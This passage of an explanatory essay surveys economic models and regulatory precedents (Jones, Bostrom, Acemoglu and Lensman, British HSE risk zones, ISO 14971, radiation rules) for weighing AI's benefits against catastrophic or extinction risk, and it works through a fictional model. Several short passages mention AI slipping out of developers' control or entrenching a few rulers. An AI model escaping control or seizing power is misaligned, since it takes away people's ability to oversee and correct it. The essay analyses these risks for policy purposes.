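*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues, concludes that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for risks that could spread everywhere and cause irreversible ruin. It separates ruin from ordinary losses, which people can recover from. A gambler who might lose everything on each bet will eventually go broke, even if every bet is favourable on average. Similarly, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction adds up to about 1% over a century and 63% over 10,000 years. Ten AI models that each carried that risk would together reach 1% in a decade.

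Taleb and colleagues would leave local dangers to ordinary analysis, so their rule is narrower than it sounds. It might not cover the fictional model, because humanity would survive a million deaths. People can also disagree about what the rule should cover. Taleb and colleagues apply it to genetically modified crops, but Weitzman thought these were far less dangerous than climate change because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes.

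The main objection is that the rule sets no limit on how much to give up to avoid ruin. It would require the world to spend $10 trillion to deflect Nordhaus's asteroid, however unlikely the impact. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which somebody demands obedience by threatening a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that AI is not such a case, because the probabilities people have proposed for an AI disaster "are very far from tiny". Such probabilities are a good reason not to dismiss the danger. But if they are that high, averaging already gives the catastrophe great weight, and nobody needs a special rule about ruin to justify caution.

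### Waiting to learn more

Economists have known since the 1970s that delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile. The calculation still uses averages, but it includes the value of what people may learn by waiting.

Suppose the event would kill 10 million people, and the fictional model's 1 in 10,000 risk is an average over two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the model would cause only its ordinary harms, and a 10% chance that it has a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of causing the event. A year of study would show which is true.

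- If the developer releases the weights now and can't take them back, the expected net benefit is $22 billion a year.
- If the developer waits, the first year brings nothing. After that, it releases the model only if it is harmless, for an expected $31.5 billion a year.

Ignoring discounting, waiting is better if people would use the model for more than about three years and four months, even though an immediate release passes the net-benefit test. If the developer could withdraw the model as soon as the study ended, releasing it now would be better, because society would gain the first year's $22 billion and still get the $31.5 billion a year afterwards. This would not hold if a catastrophe itself made withdrawal impossible.

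Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a treatment. Weitzman noticed a similar problem with climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but a country also can't recover the money it spends on clean power stations that turn out to be unnecessary.

LawAI, a research organisation, tries to avoid that trade-off with a strategy it calls "radical optionality". Governments would adopt policies that improve safety without slowing innovation much, so that they can still make good decisions about AI later. This is sensible when such policies are available, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what to do when the only effective precaution would slow innovation a lot.

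### Judging several catastrophes together

Each of these methods considers one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck argue in *Averting Catastrophes* (2014) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down when society faces several dangers, even if preventing each one is worth the cost on its own.

Suppose the world faces five dangers, and removing each one would cost a quarter of people's remaining income. A government might reasonably pay that to remove any one of them. But removing all five would cost 76% of the world's income, and people would become too poor to want to pay for removing the last few. Likewise, in Weitzman's example, a society that would give up 83% of its consumption to remove one catastrophe can't give up that much again to remove a second.

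The importance of preventing one catastrophe also depends on the others. The American Economic Association writes in a summary of the research that each possible catastrophe is a background risk for the others, so protecting power grids could change how much people would pay for protection against asteroids. A single AI model might help terrorists start an epidemic, help doctors stop one, and make it easier to attack a power grid. Assessors who consider each danger separately could approve or reject the model for reasons that would not hold if they considered the dangers together.

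### Putting a price on disasters that haven't happened

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that if an AI model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment would appear to be infinite. To address this, they suggest ALARP, the British principle that risks should be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

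ALARP gives engineers a practical rule for when to stop adding safeguards, but they could never stop if the harm were infinite, because no safeguard that made it less likely could be too burdensome. Whoever applies ALARP therefore has to treat the harm as finite, and the result again depends on how large they think it is.

Insurers might supply some of the missing numbers. Since 2017 the US Treasury has required most large insurers to estimate what they would lose in an imaginary terrorist attack. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. For an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, insurers estimated losses of more than $240 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want a similar exercise for AI disasters. The terrorism programme costs only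 $4 million to $7 million a year, and they expect writing out a disaster in detail would also help people find ways to prevent it.

The Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. A similar request about AI would help estimate the size of the harm, but not its probability. The size of the harm is the number that reversed the fictional model's result.

An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), goes further. It proposes that one group write scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The groups would repeat this many times, and each round would examine some disasters that nobody had imagined before. Keeping the groups apart should stop the writers from becoming too attached to their own scenarios, and the underwriters may find that some frightening scenarios are too implausible to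 matter.

But underwriters normally work from records of past losses, and few exist for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a national database of AI incidents because insurers lack data on how often losses occur and how large they are. A database would help insurers price common failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but it would be of little use for pricing the risk of an epidemic that has never happened.

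Insurance also can't cover the largest disasters. Trout (2024) proposes compulsory disaster insurance for AI developers, with the government covering losses that private companies can't. One of his reasons is the cost to governments after a disaster, but he admits that this doesn't apply to existential risks, because governments couldn't pay for those either. Nobody would be left to receive the payout, though premiums could still give developers a reason to be careful.

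### Does cost-benefit analysis already justify more prevention?

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley believe people who worry about catastrophes have less reason than they think to abandon cost-benefit analysis. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they argue that the standard method already justifies much more American spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if it counts only the lives of people alive today and doesn't assume infinite harm.

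About 340 million people live in the United States, so a programme that cut the chance of a disaster killing them all by 1 in 10,000 would save about 34,000 lives on average. At $13 million per life, that is worth about $440 billion. Shulman and Thornley also see a political advantage in this method, since governments already use it and voters who care little about the distant future can accept it.

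Their argument depends on knowing roughly how much a programme reduces the risk, which is as hard to measure as the risk itself. It also supports safeguards better than it supports refusing a useful model, because refusal is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs all of the model's benefits.

Averaging can justify spending a lot on safeguards even when nobody knows how large the disaster would be. Cutting the fictional model's yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 was worth about $1.17 billion a year when the event would kill a million people. If there is a 1% chance that the event would kill a billion people instead, the same safeguards are worth almost $13 billion a year.

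## What do economic models find when they weigh AI's gains against extinction?

Several economists and a philosopher have calculated how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for advanced AI that could make everyone much richer. Their answers range from about 1% to 97%, mostly because they make different assumptions about the value of extra money and extra years of life.

### Jones on growth and extinction

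The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. The AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year it also has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The society should keep running it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. He puts it at 6 for an average American, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. At first, the expected loss from the risk is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. But richer people have more to lose, so the value of life rises as the society grows. The society should stop using AI when that value reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

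How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility, where utility is a measure of how good a person's life is. With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. The society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, the number Weitzman used for people's dislike of risk, it should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%.

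If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, and the society shouldn't run the AI at all, even with log utility. Jones says the 1% and 2% risk figures are both made up. Nobody has a test that could tell one level of risk from the other.

### How one cut-off is calculated

In a second version, the society takes a single gamble. If it goes well, consumption grows by 10% a year from then on, instead of 2%. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With a curvature of 2, and today's consumption set at 1, the value of a year of life is

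u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Being dead counts as 0, and a year of life today counts as 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75. The value of a year can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now.

Jones adds up these values over the whole future, with an effective discount rate of 2% a year. Half of that is the death rate, and the other half is impatience minus the birth rate. The 7 adds up to 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. The 1/c part shrinks as people get richer, so the growth rate is added to its discount rate:

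Without AI: 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The gamble is worth taking if (1 − risk) × 341.7 is more than 325, which means a risk below 4.9%.

If AI also halved the death rate, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. The discount rate would fall to 1.5%, the total with AI would rise to 458, and the highest acceptable risk would be 29%. Each extra dollar counts for less than the one before, but an extra year of life counts in full however rich people already are. The table gives Jones's highest acceptable risk under different assumptions.

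| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Jones does this by using a much lower discount rate. With infinite wealth and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. This second result is fragile because it depends on the lower death rate bringing the effective discount rate almost to zero, which makes the future with AI look enormously valuable. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones finds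 that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of at most 50%.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which could lower the cut-offs.

In these calculations, society can't make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added the option to pause for safety, along with economic growth that doesn't depend on AI. The results were corrected in August 2025 because the original code hadn't always found the best length of pause. In the corrected results, pausing was worthwhile in some cases.

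### How much should a country spend on reducing the risk?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

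The best amount to spend satisfies

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with a cautious guess of 0.01. The risk is 1%, and the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption, so the result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

A fuller version, in which the effectiveness of spending changes with the amount spent, gives spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, spending averages 8.1% of GDP. All these figures exclude people who haven't been born yet. If Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population, the 15.8% rises to 29.5%.

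The weakest input is how much spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that at most half the risk can be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Nobody has measured either figure. If the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend would be zero, as it is in a third of the simulations. But small risks could still justify some spending, because the formula leaves out unusually cheap safeguards, such as a low-cost filter that blocks a large share of dangerous requests.

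### When is it better to adopt AI slowly?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, look mainly at disasters short of extinction, such as disinformation that damages democracy, or mass unemployment. They ask how quickly each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. A sector should switch when

this year's gain > chance that disaster strikes this year × chance that the sector can't switch back × long-run loss

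In their example, people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If it is going to cause one, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. It does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors can't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk, so the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 disaster-free years and 3% after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, and all of them after about 40.

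If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because the damage grows along with the technology's power. At the example's 4% discount rate, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% annually has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. If it grows by 3.8%, its present value is $500. The effect is this large because growth is close to the discount rate and the damage lasts forever. The sums become infinite once growth reaches 4%, so this calculation doesn't work for the 10% growth that Jones considers.

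The case for slow adoption is weaker in several situations. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, a faster-improving technology should spread faster, though still gradually. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, there would be no reason to wait once the new one was better. The calculation also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. If they learn mostly by using it, a trial in a few sectors would teach them more than waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

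Private companies tend to adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the sectors where it could do most harm until it looks safer. Another economist, Joshua Gans, finds that in many scenarios, making companies liable for harm works better than restricting them beforehand. But liability, like insurance, can't compensate people for extinction.

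### Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the people alive today. Because they will all die anyway, he compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

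(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. The 97% figure also depends on caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year. With Bostrom's "medium" discount rate of 3% a year, the same calculation gives a limit of about 44%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. The best time to wait, in years, is

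t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. Today's yearly death rate is m₀, or 2.5%, and the rate after a successful launch is m₁, or about 0.07%. If the logarithm is negative, it is best to launch immediately.

Suppose launching AI has a 20% risk of causing extinction, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and the launch would have had a 20% chance of killing them anyway, so their deaths lower the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points. The two effects almost cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months. The table gives other cases.

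| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
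| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A higher starting risk never justifies a shorter wait, and can justify a longer one. The longest waits are justified when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and if it is very fast, the safety work is soon done.

Some of these answers depend heavily on the model's other assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch now. With a 3% discount rate, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching now is best again, and if people value each extra year of life a little less than the one before, the best wait is 4.4 years. These changes make much less difference when the risk falls by 50% a year or faster.

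Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This works only if the developer can keep the finished system under control during the pause. Keeping a system inside the company doesn't make it safe, as Anthropic has warned about its own models. Bostrom also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving development to less careful countries.

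### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The table only partly supports that reading. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year should wait more than nine years, even if they care only about people alive now.

Other critics object to what the calculation leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit points out that a calculation based on years of life ignores other things people alive now want, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. He adds that in the surgery comparison, a social planner decides on the operation without asking the patient. Another commenter argues that if only the current generation counts, and only AI can give it very long lives,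 these assumptions already determine the conclusion.

Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this moral view as a whole, but that it is useful to work out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics. He also says governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might live. That may be true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. In 2003, Bostrom showed that if future people count fully, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

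Another objection is that AI could do worse than kill people, for example by giving a few rulers permanent control over everyone else. Bostrom and Jones both give the worst outcome a value of zero. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, Bostrom's limit of 97% would fall to 49%.

Critics also say Bostrom gives too little attention to other ways of extending life. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait for superintelligence, and he models a sharp fall in the death rate before launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, so in his main results he still treats AI as the only way to live much longer.

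### How quickly would waiting make AI safer?

Bostrom's optimal waiting times depend on the speed of safety research, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who has to set rules before that speed is known. The calculation uses guesses by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI if a leading developer takes 18 months to go from automated programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything.

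Suppose the regulator limits the risk in any month to about 1% and allows at most a year's delay, so that a rival can't catch up. Safety research would have to cut the final system's risk by a factor of 57, which means halving it almost six times. If the developer used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take about three months and the total would be at least 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

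One plan that could meet both is to do only safety research at first and then develop the AI at the usual speed. Even if research were only just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk would fall from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. Gan doesn't put a price on the catastrophe, so the analysis doesn't fully weigh benefits against harms, but it shows that the value of a pause depends on how the developer uses its computers during it.

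### Who benefits, and who decides?

The calculations by Jones, by Acemoglu and Lensman, and by Bostrom answer different questions about different groups of people.

| Question | Whose welfare counts? | Who decides? | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is growth worth? | Everyone, including people born later, with a discount | A planner | No |
| How much should a country spend? | People alive now, plus a future generation in one version | A typical citizen | Only by allowing more years of spending |
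| How fast should sectors adopt AI? | Everyone, through total output, with a discount | A planner, compared with private companies | Yes, it reveals how large the risk is |
| When should superintelligence be launched? | People alive now | A planner | Yes, it lowers the risk at an assumed rate |

There are good reasons to leave future generations out of at least one calculation. Shulman and Thornley warn that counting them fully would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Jones finds that a country should spend heavily on safety even without counting future people, so his result can't be dismissed as a product of unusual ethics. Bostrom's 97% is more open to ethical objection, because counting future people could overturn it.

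People alive now would also disagree with one another. Jones finds that poorer people should accept more risk, since extra money is worth more to them. Bostrom expects old or ill people to want an earlier launch than young, healthy people. A single best launch date or acceptable level of risk is therefore an average that may suit few of them. It also leaves open whether those who want to take the gamble should be allowed to impose it on the rest.

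The choice belongs mostly to competing companies and governments. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that selfish actors can be expected to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Sharing safety techniques with them might not always reduce the danger, because they could respond by launching sooner.

### Can these calculations decide whether to release a model?

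The calculations are most useful for finding which facts would change a decision. A developer that justifies a risk of extinction by promising faster growth has a weak case unless extra wealth keeps most of its value as people get richer. Its case is stronger if its AI would greatly extend lives, so it should provide evidence of that in particular. The case for a delay depends mostly on the starting risk and the speed of safety research.

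All of these calculations compare a world transformed by AI with a world without it, but one more model from one company changes both the benefits and the risk by much less. For small gains, Jones's first equation implies that the highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction is roughly the percentage by which everyone's consumption would rise, divided by 6. A model that permanently raised consumption by 0.1% would justify a risk of up to 1 in 6,000. The curvature of utility hardly matters for a gain this small, because every version of the calculation starts from the same value of life today.

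To use that limit, a company would have to exclude the benefits people would have got from a competitor's model anyway. It would also need to know whether its model's risk of causing extinction was above or below 1 in 6,000. Anthropic's estimates for new biological weapons, a less extreme danger, were much too wide for such a precise comparison.

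## Can a harm limit and a benefit test be combined?

Regulators of dangerous activities often use a two-stage test and rarely rely solely on a single calculation of benefits and harms. The EU's rules for protected nature sites and the 2016 reform of American chemicals law both use such a test. Regulators of factories, medical devices and radiation have considered benefits alongside harm limits for decades. Their systems differ mainly in whether a project that exceeds the harm limit can still be approved if its benefits are large.

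### Three zones of risk in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sorts risks into three zones. The boundaries between them are yearly chances of death, according to Risktec, a consultancy. Risks in the highest zone are intolerable, and a company has to reduce them or stop the activity unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the lowest zone are broadly acceptable, and HSE doesn't usually ask for more safeguards.

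| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Between these lines the ALARP principle applies, so a company may refuse a safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. That test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner's death. HSE hasn't fixed the ratio of cost to benefit that counts as grossly disproportionate. In its advice, it mentions costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, and two to ten times for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is.

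Suppose a safeguard would prevent one death on average, and preventing a death is valued at $13 million. Someone who wanted the largest net benefit would pay up to $13 million for the safeguard. At a multiple of ten, the company has to pay up to $130 million. The company can count production lost to the safeguard as a cost, but not the value of everything else the factory makes.

Limits on each person's risk don't work for catastrophes. The fictional model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, but because the world has about 8 billion people, this adds only about 1 in 80 million to the average person's yearly risk of death, which is broadly acceptable by the figures in the table. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore proposes a separate limit for large accidents, under which the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its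 chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 100 million a year, a thousand times stricter than the ceiling in the fictional example. HSE didn't write its rule for accidents that large, so an AI regulator couldn't simply copy it.

### Medical devices: benefits as a last resort

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, considers benefits later in the process. The manufacturer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then reduces each risk, first through the design, then with protective features, and finally with warnings and training. If the remaining risk is within that limit, the manufacturer doesn't have to show that benefits outweigh that particular risk.

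If the risk is still unacceptable and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, it may collect evidence that the benefits of using the device outweigh the risk. Without that evidence, it must change the device or its intended use, or the risk remains unacceptable. At the end, it also weighs all the remaining risks together against the benefits.

An earlier edition of the standard gave the example of surgical tools that cut with high-frequency current. These tools sometimes burn patients where an electrode touches the skin, even when they meet the relevant safety standard, but surgeons have good reasons to prefer them to other techniques.

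The standard defines benefits as improvements to people's health or care, so the manufacturer's profits don't count. But the manufacturer sets its own criterion for acceptable risk, and a lenient one would let it skip the benefit test for most individual risks. EU law partly prevents this by requiring the benefits to outweigh the risks even when each risk meets the manufacturer's criterion.

### Radiation: benefits come first

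Most countries base their radiation rules on the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which rests on three principles. Justification means that any use of radiation must do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. Dose limits cap how much radiation any one person may receive from regulated uses.

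The radiation dose limit for workers is 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and the limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. The Commission puts the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% per sievert, so a year at the workers' limit carries a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is also HSE's threshold for intolerable risk. Patients have no dose limit, because a doctor weighs the benefit and the risk for the same person.

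The justification principle excludes some uses that a harm limit would allow. International standards treat radioactive toys and jewellery as unjustified, even if the dose is tiny. The version of the fictional model with $4 billion in benefits, $5 billion in ordinary harm and no catastrophic risk would also be unjustified, because its harm exceeds its benefits.

A use of radiation that would push workers over their dose limit in normal operation isn't allowed, whatever its benefit, but under ISO 14971 a device that fails its risk criterion can still be accepted because of its benefits. When a project has to pass both tests, the order hardly matters, except that doing the quicker test first saves work. When a benefit can justify exceeding the limit, the strength of the limit depends on how hard it is to justify an exception.

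### A two-stage test for the fictional model

Suppose the fictional AI model has to meet the harm limit and then pass the benefit test. Its chance of catastrophe is ten times the limit of 1 in 100,000, so it fails at the first stage, and nobody needs to consider its net benefit of $33.7 billion a year.

The developer then adds safeguards that cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 200,000. They also block some useful answers, so the model's benefits fall from $40 billion to $34 billion. The ordinary harm stays at $5 billion. The expected number of deaths is now five a year, which costs $65 million, and the sum in billions is

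34 − 5 − 0.065 = 28.9

The safer version is under the ceiling and has a net benefit of $28.9 billion, so it passes both stages. Someone who only subtracted harms from benefits would have chosen the original, whose net benefit is $4.8 billion a year higher.

That $4.8 billion is the cost of the ceiling. The safeguards give up $6 billion in benefits to prevent 95 expected deaths, or about $63 million per death, nearly five times the usual value of $13 million. A regulator using the British approach might require them even without a ceiling, because a cost of five times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate if the threshold is ten times the benefit, though it would be if the threshold were three.

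The price also depends on how many people the event would kill. The table shows each version's net benefit in billions of dollars a year.

| Deaths in the event | Original version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| 10 million | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| 100 million | −95 | 22.5 |
| 1 billion | −1,265 | −36 |

If the catastrophe would kill more than about 4.9 million people, simply subtracting harms from benefits also favours the safer version. The ceiling therefore works like insurance. It costs $4.8 billion a year if the catastrophe would be fairly small, but it prevents a very bad decision if it would be larger than the developer thinks.

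The last row is a reason to keep the second stage. A 1 in 200,000 chance meets a ceiling set for events that kill a million people, but if the event would kill a billion, the expected loss is $65 billion a year and the model does more harm than good. The regulator could also set a stricter ceiling for larger events, as the Dutch nuclear rule does.

### What researchers and companies have proposed for AI

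Koessler and colleagues discuss setting two risk limits, as Britain does, with a duty to keep reducing risks that fall between them. They recommend that companies define risk limits and use them to help choose capability thresholds. For now, companies would base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because nobody can estimate the risks reliably enough. They would consider benefits only when setting the risk limits.

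AI companies already use two thresholds in sequence, one for dangerous capabilities and one for the risk that remains after safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Using these thresholds in sequence resembles a two-stage test, but both are about harm.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that without thresholds set in advance, decisions may become more ad hoc, which makes it harder to weigh benefits against risks. Anthropic's current policy has this weakness because it sets no fixed ceiling.

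Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits advanced AI, and they describe other ways to choose among options. One is Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most. The table above is a very small version of this, and the safer model does better in three of its four rows. Ziosi and colleagues caution that these methods are largely untested for advanced AI.

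The doubts about cost-benefit analysis are less serious when a harm limit is applied first. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, it accounts for only $65 million of the safer version's total. A tenfold error in its probability would change the net benefit by about $0.6 billion, which wouldn't affect the verdict. Harms that have no agreed price, such as discrimination, would still be hard to weigh in the second stage, so rights would need separate protection.

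### Who sets the ceiling?

HSE's limits grew out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to HSE, he believed that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and that people had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked. HSE published the first version of its guidelines in 1988 and later extended the approach to other industries, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses.

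The figures came largely from existing practice. Risktec explains that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 for workers because it was close to the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. That makes the limit lenient for safer industries, including offshore oil and gas. The limit also implicitly reflects a judgment about benefits, since people presumably tolerated those deaths because they wanted what those industries produced.

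Setting a ceiling for AI would involve a similar judgment. Apart from the catastrophe, the original fictional model has a net benefit of $35 billion a year. The expected catastrophic loss would cancel that benefit at a ceiling of 1 in 370, and the first stage would then repeat the second. At a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $0.13 billion, so the regulator in effect demands about $270 of benefit for each dollar of expected catastrophic loss. That ratio may be reasonable for a harm nobody can undo, but the regulator should publish it so that people can dispute it.

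RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, points out that people who bear a risk without sharing the benefits may want a lower limit. A company is poorly placed to speak for them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits for AI, and in American aviation the regulator already decides how often catastrophic failures may happen. But AI regulators have little precedent to follow. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

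### Stopping just under the line

A ceiling gives developers a reason to stop adding safeguards once they meet it. Suppose a third version of the fictional model has a risk just under 1 in 100,000 and benefits of $36 billion. Its net benefit would be about $30.9 billion, $2 billion more than the safer version's, so a developer maximising net benefit would choose it.

This is legitimate, and even the British duty to keep reducing risk might not prevent it. Moving to the safer version would prevent five expected deaths but give up $2 billion in benefits, or $400 million per death prevented. That is about 31 times the usual value of preventing a death, and a regulator would probably call the cost grossly disproportionate.

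A developer who aims for the limit has no room for error, and Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits also give companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. A safety margin helps with both problems. The EU's code of practice requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave margins out of their own frameworks. If a regulator assumed that the true risk could be three times the estimate, the estimate would have to be below 1 in 300,000, and both the third version and the safer one would fail.

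Developers can also appear to meet a harm limit by dividing up the risk. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses HSE's figures. One easy mistake is to compare each hazard separately with a limit meant for a worker's total risk. If that limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, ten hazards that each carry a 1 in 2,000 chance would all pass, although together they would expose the worker to a risk of about 1 in 200, five times the limit.

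AI companies mostly judge biological, cyber and other dangers one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues say it isn't clear how to combine them, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some industries accept a risk if the company has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. If an AI regulator allowed this, a developer could offset its model's biological weapons risk with the cyberattacks the model prevents. Benefits would then count in the first stage, which is meant to assess only harms. A separate limit for each catastrophic danger, plus one for the total, would prevent this.

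### Can anyone measure the risk well enough?

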